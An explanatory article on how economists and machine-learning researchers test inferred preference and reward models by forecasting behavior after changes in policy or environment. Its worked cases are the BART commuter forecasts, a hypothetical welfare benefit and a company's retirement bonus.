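# Testing estimated preference models by predicting behavior under new policies and environments

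## What it means to test a preference model on changed conditions

A preference model is a mathematical description of what people want, inferred from what they do. It combines a function that gives each option a number with a rule for how people choose given those numbers. Economists call the function a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains software by trial and error to collect a numerical score, researchers call it a reward function. Transport planners fit such models to commuters' choices among car, bus and train. Labor economists fit them to decisions about work and retirement, and machine-learning researchers fit them to drivers' routes or the movements of a skilled human operator.

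Researchers estimate preference models largely to predict behavior under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars more heavily than almost any other country, and the tax has varied little, so researchers can learn little from Danish history about what a much lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a team of economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same consumers would buy under other rates. Such a forecast depends on the assumption that people's preferences stay the same when their options change. Researchers can test that assumption by changing the conditions, or waiting for someone else to change them, and comparing the forecast with what people then do.

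### From choices to preferences

The workhorse is the multinomial logit model. It treats the value of each option to a person as a part the researcher can describe, V, plus a random part that only the person knows. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, then the probability of choosing option *a* is

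$$P(a)=\frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. Only differences in V matter. With two options, a lead of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, a researcher writes V as a formula with unknown weights (so much off for each minute of travel, so much for each dollar of fare) and searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The formula also fixes the ratio of any two options' probabilities whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which can cause trouble when a new option appears.

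Many choices have consequences that arrive later. A worker who retires this year gives up next year's wage and perhaps a larger pension. The forward-looking version of the model therefore replaces V with a quantity Q, which adds the value of what comes next:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$$

Here *s* is the person's current situation, *a* is the action, and *r* is the immediate reward. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and *p* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*. The logarithm at the end is the expected value of arriving in *s′* and choosing again there. Q appears on both sides, so a computer has to solve the equation for all situations together. The logit formula, with Q in place of V, then gives the choice probabilities.

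Two fields arrived at this equation separately. Econometricians call the model dynamic discrete choice. In machine learning, it underlies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates a reward function from observed sequences of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two are the same model when the random parts have mean zero and unit scale and the machine-learning version gives entropy (randomness in behavior) a weight of one. The fields explain the apparent randomness of choices differently. Econometricians attribute it to factors that people respond to but the observer cannot see, whereas in IRL the agent values some randomness in its own behavior. No record of situations and actions can distinguish these explanations. Testing a learned reward in robotics is therefore closely related to testing a retirement model.

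### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Someone who keeps working at 66 may enjoy the job, expect a small pension, or face a rule that penalizes leaving early. Preferences, beliefs and constraints all affect the same decision, and many combinations produce identical behavior under one set of conditions.

Many different sets of rewards can fit the same observed choices. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a researcher has thirty rewards to find, even if they already know the discount factor and what people believe about the future. The observed choice probabilities supply only twenty independent numbers, because the three in each situation must sum to one.

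Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that people choose it. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in every situation, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the future term in the equation for Q vanishes. Applying the logit formula to these log probabilities then returns exactly the behavior in the data, so the model fits perfectly even though its reward is only a copy of that behavior.

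A reward copied from observed choices can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter turns left every morning because the road on the left leads to a bridge. The copied reward credits the left turn itself. If the bridge closes, the term for future rewards is still zero, so the model still predicts a left turn. A reward for reaching work would fit the earlier mornings equally well but would predict a different route after the closure.

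Researchers narrow down the rewards that fit the data by making assumptions. They commonly fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, for instance by setting the value of giving up and leaving to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly, but its predictions for new conditions may be wrong. They also cite a proof that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, and other work showing that some predictions are the same for all the rewards that fit well.

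A good fit is also weaker evidence when researchers have reached it by repeatedly checking the fit and revising the model. Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe this practice in *The Best of Both Worlds*, a survey of studies that combine experiments with economic models. Models with different structures can fit equally well after such revisions, and the usual statistical tests become too easy to pass because they don't adjust for the earlier attempts. Todd and Wolpin favor using a holdout sample, which is data that researchers keep out of estimation and use only to check predictions.

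### Holding preferences fixed

A holdout sample drawn at random from the same people under the same rules checks for overfitting, but the copied reward above would pass it easily. A test on changed conditions asks for more:

1. Estimate the utility or reward function from choices made under the old conditions.
2. Freeze those estimates.
3. Put the new price, tax, option or environment in place of the old one.
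4. Recompute what people would choose. In a forward-looking model this means solving for Q again, because a change in one place alters the value of every situation that leads there.
5. Compare the result with what people did.

The test depends on the second step, which assumes that the estimated preferences stay the same when the policy or environment changes. Economists call this assumption structural invariance. Todd and Wolpin credit it to Jacob Marschak, writing in 1953, and to Robert Lucas. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) define "structure" as whatever is invariant in this sense. On this usage, a structural model is an econometric model that specifies preferences, constraints and the decision rule separately, so that a researcher can change the constraints while keeping the preferences fixed.

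The classic argument for the separation comes from Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Large economic models at the time consisted of fitted rules of behavior, such as how much households spend out of each dollar of after-tax income. Lucas pointed out that these rules are people's best responses to their circumstances, so a change of policy changes the rules too. For example, if the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, households that plan ahead cut their spending only a little, because their long-run income has hardly changed. A rule fitted in ordinary years predicts too large a cut, even though the households' wish to keep spending steady may not have changed. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over the short term, but argued that this success was irrelevant to whether they could be used to compare policies.

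The argument undermines fitted rules of behavior, but it does not show that preferences are more stable. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust raises the possibility that no truly policy-invariant parameters exist. Lucas also argued that outsiders can predict people's responses to a new policy only if both agree on what the policy is. A forecast can therefore be wrong because people misunderstood a reform, even if the estimates of their preferences were exactly right.

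### A welfare benefit, with numbers

In one group of cases, the test doesn't need a formula for utility. In Todd and Wolpin's example, a government plans a welfare benefit for unmarried mothers who do not work. No such benefit exists yet, so there are no past responses to study. The table applies their algebra to illustrative numbers.

| | Other income | Wage | To spend if she works | To spend if she does not |
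|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A, no benefit | 200 | 500 | 700 | 200 |
| Woman A, offered 150 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 350 |
| Woman B, no benefit | 350 | 350 | 700 | 350 |

With the benefit on offer, A would have 700 if she works and 350 if she doesn't, which is the choice B already faces. In general, a benefit *b* has the same effect on a woman's budget as adding *b* to her other income and subtracting *b* from her wage. If women care only about what they can spend and whether they work, the behavior of women like B shows how A would respond. If 80% of women in A's position and 65% of those in B's work today, for example, the forecast is that the benefit will cut employment among women like A by 15 percentage points. Averaging this comparison over every woman who has a counterpart in the data gives the forecast for the whole program.

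The method assumes that B resembles A in her taste for work, which is doubtful if women with low wages and more outside income differ in other ways. It also requires a match for each woman, but a woman with a wage of 100 would need one whose wage is minus 50, and there are none. To predict behavior beyond the range of the data, a researcher has to choose a specific utility function and assume that its shape holds there. An earlier paper, *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006), applied the same reasoning to wage subsidies, income transfers and payments for school attendance.

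Now suppose that claiming welfare carries a stigma. A woman without a job can either claim the benefit and bear the stigma or go without. If the stigma feels as bad to A as losing 60, the benefit is worth only 90 to her, and her true counterpart is a woman with other income of 290 and a wage of 410, so the forecast based on B exaggerates the fall in employment. If the stigma feels as bad as losing 150 or more, the benefit does not change A's behavior.

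No amount of data from before the program can show the size of this stigma effect, because it appears only in women who are eligible for the benefit and do not claim it. Even that evidence is unreliable if the survey misjudges who is eligible. Some other feelings about a program do not cause this problem. Todd and Wolpin (2006) note that if people get satisfaction from a wage subsidy regardless of their hours, that satisfaction drops out of the comparison. Stigma remains, because only those who stop working and claim the benefit bear it.

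A researcher with data from a randomized experiment can get around the problem by estimating the model, including stigma, on the women who were offered the benefit and then predicting the behavior of those who were not.

### Where the changed conditions come from

A randomized experiment offers the cleanest test. The researcher fits the model to either the treated group or the control group and forecasts the behavior of the other. Todd and Wolpin trace the approach to a 1985 study by David Wise, who estimated a model of housing demand on the control group of a rent-subsidy experiment and forecast the subsidy's effect on the treated families. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything but the program, even traits nobody measured, so a bad forecast suggests a problem with the model. Galiani and Pantano also rank such experiments first for checking predictions. But the experiments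 are narrow, since most try a single version of a program for a year or two.

Later reforms are bigger and messier changes on which to test a model. The researcher estimates the model before a new train line opens or a pension rule changes, then waits for the outcome. Prices, incomes and the mix of people may all change meanwhile. The forecast also needs auxiliary inputs, which are quantities other than preferences, such as how long a trip will take or who will apply. An error in these inputs can make a sound preference model predict badly or a bad one predict well. However, a forecast written down before the reform cannot have been adjusted to fit the result.

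Researchers can also hold out a region, fitting the model in some places and predicting behavior in others where roads, prices or rules differ. The people differ too, so a failed prediction may reflect different tastes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city driving. If their estimate mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and badly on country roads.

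In a simulated change, the researcher alters a computer environment, for example by disabling two legs of a simulated walking robot, and trains the software from scratch on the learned reward. The researcher usually wrote the true reward, and so can measure exactly how much of it the software loses by training on the learned one. But the demonstrations come from an agent built to fit the theory, so success does not show that people fit it.

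### What counts as a pass

Todd and Wolpin write that a model passes if its forecasts are "sufficiently" accurate (their quotation marks). There is no agreed threshold for accuracy. Studies use at least four standards, and the same forecast can meet some and fail others.

Suppose the predicted 15-point fall in employment has an error band of 9 to 21 points. If the measured fall is 4 points, the forecast has the right sign, but it is nearly four times the measured fall, which lies outside the band. It also does worse than a baseline forecast of no change, which misses by 4 points while the model misses by 11. If the measured fall is 10 points, the forecast has the right sign, the measured fall lies within the band, and the model misses by 5 points while the baseline misses by 10, though the model still overstates the fall by half.

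Predicting the right sign is weak evidence for a model when theory and common sense already agree on the sign, as they do for a benefit that pays people not to work. Checking whether the result falls within the prediction's error band is a better test, but a wide band makes it easy to pass. A band running from a 40-point fall to a 10-point rise, for example, would contain either result. The size of the effect matters most to a government estimating what a program will cost.

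The comparison with a "no change" baseline most directly tests whether the inferred preferences were useful. The copied reward also predicts no change when an action starts to lead somewhere new, so a model that cannot beat this baseline has done no better than a record of past behavior. But when a reform barely changes behavior, the baseline is nearly correct, and even a good preference model may predict less accurately.

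## Forecasting a new train line: San Francisco, 1972 to 1975

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) is an electric railway serving San Francisco and its suburbs. Its opening in the early 1970s gave Daniel McFadden, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, a chance to test a preference model on a way of getting to work that commuters had not yet tried. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with travel time. McFadden explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that these models are of little help when a city reroutes a bus line or builds a railway. He proposed to model each commuter's choice instead. His team ran one survey in 1972 and a larger one in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

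According to the official forecast, BART would carry about 15% of all work trips. McFadden reports that his team's model predicted 6.3%, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Reference works such as Econlib repeat this account, and McFadden later won a Nobel Prize for the underlying method. The official forecast was much too high. Melvin Webber, who worked on Berkeley's studies of BART's impact, wrote in ACCESS Magazine that BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

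Kenneth Train, also at Berkeley, reported much worse results from what looks like the same test. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), Train's model predicted that 25.9% of commuters would use public transport, but only 18.9% did. It also predicted that 7.53% would walk to a BART station and take the train, about twelve times the actual 0.63%.

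### The commuters and the model

Train fitted a multinomial logit model to the choices 771 workers made before BART was an option for them. (Train dates this sample to 1972, but McFadden dates it to 1973, before BART began to run across the bay.) Of these workers, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The value V of each option depended on its cost relative to the worker's wage, on the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting, and on facts about the household, such as the number of cars per driver.

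Each minute of walking lowered V by 0.0689, so ten extra minutes of walking a day halved the odds that someone would take the bus rather than drive. Those ten minutes deterred people as much as losing 24 minutes' pay.

The model also added a constant to V for each option to represent everything the researchers had not measured. The constant for walking to a bus was set to zero as the reference point. Driving to a bus had a constant of −5.49, though other terms, such as the one for cars per driver, partly offset it. Small and Winston (1998), in *The Demand for Transportation*, discuss a simpler version of the model and suggest that such negative constants may reflect hard-to-measure inconveniences, like getting from the car to the bus stop or arranging a carpool.

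The estimated preferences depended heavily on which variables the model included. McFadden's 1978 chapter in *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* gives two versions fitted to the same 771 workers. In the simpler version, commuters would pay 49% of their hourly wage to avoid an hour in any vehicle. In the fuller version, which Train tested, they would pay 227% to avoid an hour in a car and 91% to avoid an hour on a bus. The fuller version fitted better, raising the share of correct predictions from 58.5% to 67.8%, but Train acknowledges that its values of time were higher than expected. Train had arrived at it after "extensive testing of specifications", the practice that makes Todd and Wolpin distrust a good fit.

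### Adding a train to the formula

A logit model can include a new option with one extra term. Suppose a commuter drives with probability 60%, carpools with probability 20% and takes the bus with probability 20%. The exponentials of V for these options are in the ratio 6:2:2. If a train opens with the same V as the bus, it adds 2 to the total, raising it from 10 to 12. The commuter now drives with probability 50% and chooses each of the other three options with probability of about 17%. Driving is still three times as likely as taking the bus, because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps that ratio constant. Small and Winston point out that, under IIA, a new mode draws passengers from all the existing modes in proportion to their shares.

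The extra term still requires a value of V for the train. Train's team could calculate times and costs from a computer simulation of the transport network. The constants were harder to estimate, because commuters' past choices held no information about BART's unmeasured qualities. Train gave walking or taking a bus to BART the same constant as walking to a bus, and driving to BART the same constant as driving to a bus. This meant assuming that commuters would like a train exactly as much as a bus with the same travel time and cost.

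### One model, two results

The 6.3% and the 25.9% come from the same model. McFadden's 1978 chapter prints the same weights as Train's paper, apart from what look like printing errors, and tests them on 631 people in 1975. Train's sample had 635 because it also included four people who had walked to BART. After finding that the model predicted walking to BART badly, Train removed those four people, deleted the option from everyone else's choices and recalculated the shares.

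| Share of commuters (%) | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without those four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

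The two right-hand columns match the figures in McFadden's 2002 article for every mode of travel. With all the options included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of commuters, nearly double the actual 6.8%. The official forecast of 15% was only a little further off.

Train had a reasonable motive for the recalculation, which was to see how the model performed on the other options once the faulty one was out of the way. But nobody could have done this before BART opened, because nobody knew which option would fail. The 6.3% is also not a forecast from before the opening in another sense. The researchers applied the old weights to people they interviewed in 1975, using estimates of travel conditions in that year. Webber recalls that McFadden projected about half of BART's official ridership before service began, so an earlier forecast may well have existed, but the famous figure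 comes from the later calculation. (The economists who forecast the effects of Boston's school-choice reform published their predictions in advance.)

Even the recalculated figure was accurate partly by luck. Most of the 6.3% consists of people driving to BART, whose predicted share was 5.3% with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of about 0.5% to 10%. McFadden concedes in his chapter that the forecast was more accurate than one could expect given errors of this size, and reports that the model failed a formal statistical test of whether it explained the 1975 data.

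The model also predicted the number of riders much more precisely than it predicted who they would be. It predicted that 33 of the 631 people would drive to BART, and 33 did. The people who drove had an average predicted probability of 27% of doing so, about five times the average for the whole sample but still far too low to identify them.

A forecast of no change would have predicted public transport's share better than the full model did. In the sample from before BART, 21.3% of workers used public transport. Predicting the same share for 1975 would have missed the actual figure by 2.4 percentage points, whereas the full model missed it by 7. The model also predicted that 53.2% would drive alone, down from 55.6% in the earlier sample, but the actual share was 59.5%. The comparison is rough because the two samples may have differed in ways unrelated to BART. A no-change forecast would also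 have been useless for planning the railway, since it puts BART's ridership at zero.

### Red buses and blue buses

Train first suspected IIA, which causes trouble when two options are close substitutes. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example. A commuter can drive or take a blue bus, the travel times are equal, and a logit model gives each option a probability of one half. Then a red bus is added that is identical except for its color. Commuters who don't care about color should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, but the model now gives each of the three options a probability of one third. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus.

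Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, adds that the prediction would make sense if the second bus shortened waiting times or added seats. The mistake is to treat an option as new when it gives drivers nothing they didn't already have.

Many reward models for language models rely on the same assumption. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit formula with two options. If people prefer response A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1. When developers use the same rewards to predict choices from a longer list, adding a near copy of one response lowers the predicted share of every other response, just as adding the red bus lowers the predicted share of drivers.

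Nested logit is the usual remedy. The researcher groups similar options into a nest and gives the whole nest a single value:

$$I_{\text{nest}}=\lambda\,\log\sum_{j\in\text{nest}}e^{V(j)/\lambda}$$

The person chooses among nests by the logit formula, with I in place of V, and then chooses within the nest by the same formula, with V/λ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how different the options in the nest are. At λ = 1 the model is an ordinary logit, and the share of commuters who drive in the bus example falls from half to a third. At λ = 0.5 it falls to 41%. As λ approaches 0, the model treats the two buses as one option, and the share who drive approaches half.

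This problem could easily arise with BART. Commuters could reach a bus in two ways and a train in three, and a logit model treats these as five separate alternatives to the car. That should make the forecast for public transport too high, as it was. To check this explanation, Train fitted two models without IIA. In both, a commuter first chooses among driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then picks a particular bus or train option. In the "Maximum" model, the appeal of public transport depends only on the bus or train option the commuter is most likely to take, so a near duplicate doesn't increase it. In the "Log-sum" model, which is related to nested logit, the appeal depends on the combined qualities of all the options.

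The ordinary logit had overpredicted the use of public transport by 37%. The Maximum model overpredicted it by 35%, and the Log-sum model by 22%. Train concluded that IIA was not a primary cause of the error, though it may have contributed. IIA may have contributed more than that wording suggests, since the Log-sum model removed about two fifths of the overprediction. But more than half remained, and McFadden reports in his chapter that the logit model passed all but two of a series of tests for IIA on Bay Area commuting data. The two failures seemed to indicate problems with the data.

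### The walk to the station

Most of the overprediction came from one option, walking to BART. Train considered two ways this option might differ from walking to a bus. The first was that commuters might weigh the same quality differently for the two options. For example, a minute's walk to BART might be more unpleasant than a minute on an ordinary sidewalk, because many stations stood among parking lots. Train tested for such differences in walking, riding, waiting and transferring, and found none that were statistically significant.

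The other possibility was that BART had qualities no existing option shared. When Train refitted the model to choices made after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly below zero, the value the forecast had borrowed from the bus. Commuters disliked something about the option, or about the circumstances in which it was available, that the model had not measured. If all commuters were alike, lowering the prediction from 7.53% to 0.63% would require reducing V by about 2.5, which is equivalent to adding 37 minutes of walking a day.

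This error could have occurred even if no one's preferences changed. Commuters in 1972 may already have had the tastes that would keep them from walking to BART. But none of their choices at the time depended on those tastes, so the survey could not reveal them, and better estimates of the existing weights would not have corrected the forecast.

Train traced the remaining, smaller errors to faulty data. The team had simulated networks for 1965 and 1980, and the 1980 network included many bus lines that planners expected to add. To represent 1975, the team deleted the bus lines that did not yet exist from the 1980 network but left the walking times unchanged. Fewer bus lines mean longer walks, so the simulated walks were too short. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the 1975 sample, although bus service had hardly changed. The short simulated walks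 would explain why the model still predicted too many bus riders after Train removed the option of walking to BART. The walking times to BART were fairly accurate because the station locations were better known.

Train called these conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with travel times calculated by hand. McFadden later gave a similar account, in which the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. The full model implied that 61% of BART's riders would walk to the station, but only 9% did. An agency that relied on that forecast would have provided too little parking and too few connecting buses.

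McFadden's description of the walking problem suggests that people minded each minute of walking more than the model assumed, while Train's tests point to a fixed dislike of walking to BART, however long the walk. Only four people in the 1975 sample walked to BART, so the data could hardly have shown which explanation was right.

McFadden recommends asking people more about what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations, to learn how they perceive a product that does not exist yet. Their answers could supply the missing constant. But Betancourt cautions that people may value options differently in hypothetical and real choices, so the answers need checking too.

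### When tastes differ

Another way to avoid IIA is to let people have different tastes. In an example from McFadden's chapter, shoppers divide equally between downtown and a mall. Then a second mall opens, as attractive and as close as the first. A logit model that treats all shoppers alike predicts that downtown's share will fall from 50% to 33%, although one would expect the new mall to take customers only from the old one.

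Now suppose the shoppers form two equal groups, one that goes downtown 95% of the time and one that goes to the mall 95% of the time. Applied to each group separately, the logit formula predicts that the first will go downtown 90.5% of the time and the second 2.6%, for an average of 46.5%. IIA still holds within each group but not in the population as a whole, and most of the error disappears.

Mixed logit extends this idea to groups that the researcher cannot identify. It assumes that the weights in V vary from person to person, estimates the distribution of those weights, and averages the logit probabilities over it. If a population contains both devoted drivers and devoted bus riders, the model then predicts that few drivers will switch to the red bus.

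The drawback is that different distributions of taste can fit the same choices but give different predictions for a new option. Suppose a researcher knows only that half of commuters drive and half take the blue bus. If every commuter picks each with probability one half, adding the red bus cuts the car's share to a third. If instead half the commuters almost always drive and half almost never do, the car keeps nearly all of its 50%. Both descriptions fit the original data perfectly, and so do others that put the car's share anywhere in between. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) shows more generally that with mixed logit, observed choices from some sets of options may determine choices from a new set only to within a range.

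Mixed logit can also look better in estimation than in forecasting. If a researcher has several choices by the same person, the model can use some of them to predict the others. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) points out that for someone with no recorded choices, the model can only forecast an average over the whole population. Planners of a new line usually need this kind of forecast.

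### Later evidence on added and removed options

Logit, nested logit and mixed logit cannot predict that a new option will make an existing one more popular. Suppose commuters choose between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap bus, and the railway adds a second train that costs as much as the first but takes longer. Hardly anyone would choose the second train, but the comparison may make the fast train look like a better deal and raise its share from, say, 40% to 50%. Psychologists call this a decoy effect. The three models rule it out because they give each option a value that does not depend on what else is available, so a new option can take commuters away from the existing ones but cannot add to them.

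The similarity effect, in which a new option takes customers mainly from the options it resembles, is easier to model. This is the red bus problem, which nested and mixed logit can both represent. Betancourt warns that the values people place on options can depend on how many there are and on the order in which they appear, so researchers should be careful about carrying estimates from one context to another. This warning applies to both effects.

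Recent comparisons of choice models often don't change the options. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) also uses data on San Francisco commuters, who choose among six ways of getting to work, and compares logit, nested logit and a more flexible model on held-out choices. One baseline predicts that people will choose each option as often as they did in the data used for fitting. This only works if the same sets of options appear in both the fitting and held-out data, so the comparison doesn't test how well the models predict choices when new options are introduced. The paper also cautions that prediction on held-out data favors models with many parameters.

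Hospital closures are a closer parallel to the BART test, though they remove an option instead of adding one. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2022), in *Using disaster-induced closures to evaluate discrete choice models of hospital demand*, studied natural disasters that unexpectedly shut hospitals. They fitted standard models to patients' choices before each disaster and predicted where the closed hospital's patients would go. When a large share of those patients moved to one particular hospital, every standard model predicted too small a share. IIA would produce an error in this direction because it spreads the patients over all the remaining hospitals in proportion to each hospital's popularity, even when many patients want the closest substitute. Raval and colleagues also consider the influence of differences in patients' willingness to travel and of changes in where doctors practiced after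 the disaster. Doctors moving would be an error in the inputs, like BART's walking times, and could make the forecast wrong even if the model had patients' preferences right.

*How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), by the same economists, compares machine-learning algorithms with the traditional models on closures of this kind. The algorithms predicted patients' choices more accurately, but their advantage shrank when the disasters changed which hospitals patients could use.

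## Retirement models and an unexpected pension bonus

BART offered commuters qualities that no earlier option had. Responses to a cash bonus should be easier to predict, because a model fitted to people's responses to wages and pensions already includes an estimate of how much they value money. In 1982 a Fortune 500 company unexpectedly offered its older office workers a bonus if they retired that year. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise, who had earlier tested a housing model against a rent-subsidy experiment, used the offer to compare three models of retirement. Their paper, *Three Models of Retirement* (1992), fitted each model to departures in 1980 and used it to predict departures in 1982.

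### The pension plan and the bonus

The sample consisted of 993 men in nonmanagerial office jobs who were at least 50 at the start of 1980. The company's records showed when each man left but not whether he then took another job, so the study counts every departure as a retirement.

The ordinary pension plan already gave the men strong reasons to leave at particular ages. A man who left before 55 and drew his pension early lost about 7% of it for each year before 65. If he stayed until 55, he lost only about 3% a year. For one typical employee, reaching 55 at the company raised the value of his future benefits from about $33,000 to $56,000, a gain of more than a year's pay. After 62 or 63, another year's work added almost nothing to his lifetime income, because the pension he gave up was worth nearly as much as his wages.

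The 1982 offer paid a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary to those who left during the year. It covered everyone over 65, as well as men between 55 and 65 who had earned a company pension. The largest bonuses usually went to men between 58 and 62. Of the original 993 men, 800 still worked at the company and formed the test group.

### Three ways to model the decision

A probit model is similar to a logit model, but the random part of each choice follows a normal distribution. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten versions. In the most detailed one, a man's chance of leaving depends on the pension and Social Security benefits he has built up, how much they would grow if he worked another year, and his wage for that year, but not on what he could gain by working longer.

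The option value rule looks further. A man of age *t* compares retiring now with retiring at each later age up to 70, when the company required him to leave. The value of planning to retire at age *r* is

$$V_t(r)=\sum_{s=t}^{r-1}\beta^{s-t}\,Y_s^{\gamma}+\sum_{s=r}^{S}\beta^{s-t}\,[k\,B_s(r)]^{\gamma}$$

Here *Y* is his wage at each age *s*, *B* is his retirement income if he retires at age *r*, and *S* is the last age he could reach. As before, β is the discount factor, while γ sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. *k* is how many dollars of wages he would trade for one dollar of income that he doesn't have to work for. The full model also weights each year by his chance of being alive and adds random terms. If he expects to be better off retiring at the best later date than retiring now, he keeps working and repeats the comparison the next year.

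Dynamic programming treats the same decision as a dynamic discrete choice between working and retiring. A man who works another year can decide again at the end of it, when he knows more, and the model includes the value of that later choice in the value of continuing to work. The option value rule omits this value because it compares fixed retirement dates.

Rust explains the difference with a two-year example, in a comment printed with a follow-up study, Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1994), *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement*. Suppose a man earns 100 a year, his pension would be 75, and he values each pension dollar as much as 1.6 dollars of wages. A year of retirement is worth 120 to him. He should retire now, because that gives him 240 over the two years, compared with 220 if he works one year and then retires, and 200 if he works both years.

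Now suppose that next year's wage is equally likely to be 20 or 180. The average is still 100, so the option value rule still has him retire. But if he works this year, he can retire next year if the wage is 20 and keep working if it is 180. He gets 120 in one case and 180 in the other, an average of 150. Working this year is worth 250, more than the 240 from retiring now. The expected maximum (150) exceeds the maximum of the expected values (120), and the gap grows with uncertainty about the future.

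Dynamic programming gives the right answer for someone who wants the highest expected value, but it takes more computation. Lumsdaine and colleagues wanted to know whether the extra complexity made the model a better or worse description of how employees decide.

### Predicted and actual departures in 1982

The table gives the percentage of men of each age who left during the year. The dynamic programming column is for a version with Gumbel-distributed random terms, as in logit.

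| Age | Actual 1981 | Actual 1982 | Option value forecast for 1982 | Dynamic programming forecast for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 61 | 15.9 | 50.8 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
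| 63 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

Both models correctly predicted a very large response. Assuming that the 1981 rates would continue in 1982 gives an average error of 23 percentage points across these ages, compared with 13.5 for the option value rule and 13 for dynamic programming. These averages weight every age equally, although few men were still working at the oldest ages.

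The models did badly among the youngest eligible men. At 55, 56 and 57, the no-change forecast was more accurate than either model. These errors accumulate from one age to the next, which matters to an employer planning its workforce. If a group of 50-year-olds left at the actual 1982 rates as they aged, 38% would be gone by the end of age 58. The option value forecast implies 64% and the dynamic programming forecast 70%, while the 1981 rates imply 28%. By the end of age 62, the two models' forecasts are 96% and 99%, close to the actual 95%.

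The probits did much worse, and no one could have predicted this from their fit to the 1980 data. The chi-square statistic in the next table adds up the squared gaps between predicted and actual departures at each age, scaled for chance variation. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Misfit in 1980 (used for fitting) | Misfit in 1982 (bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with age and a calculated option value | 35.5 | 108.2 |
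| Probit with pensions, Social Security and wages | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, Gumbel errors | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal errors | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The probit that included age predicted almost no response to the bonus. Its estimates reflected the higher departure rate among older men, and the bonus did not change anyone's age. Like the copied reward in the bridge example, this probit records what people do but not why. The detailed probit had the best fit in 1980 but greatly overpredicted departures in 1982. Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute this failure to the one-year horizon.

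They conclude that dynamic programming approximated behavior no better than the simpler option value rule, and that the option value rule did slightly better in the bonus year. Dynamic programming did better on the chi-square statistics, but the option value rule did better on cumulative departures. The data cover one company and only a few dozen men for most ages, which is too little to establish which model predicts better.

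### Similar forecasts from different preferences

The two versions of dynamic programming passed the same test, but their estimates of the men's preferences were very different. With Gumbel errors the estimated discount factor was 0.62, so a dollar five years away was worth 9 cents. With normal errors it was 0.92, making the same dollar worth 64 cents. A stronger estimated taste for retirement partly offset the greater patience in the second version, where a dollar received without working was worth 2.98 dollars of wages, compared with 1.88 in the first.

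Rust found this "a bit disturbing" and expected the models to disagree about other pension policies. Rust thought the option value rule and dynamic programming gave similar forecasts because the researchers had estimated only small random terms and had assumed that workers knew their future wages. The freedom to decide later is worth little when there is so little uncertainty, but it could be worth a lot under a pension whose value depends on the stock market.

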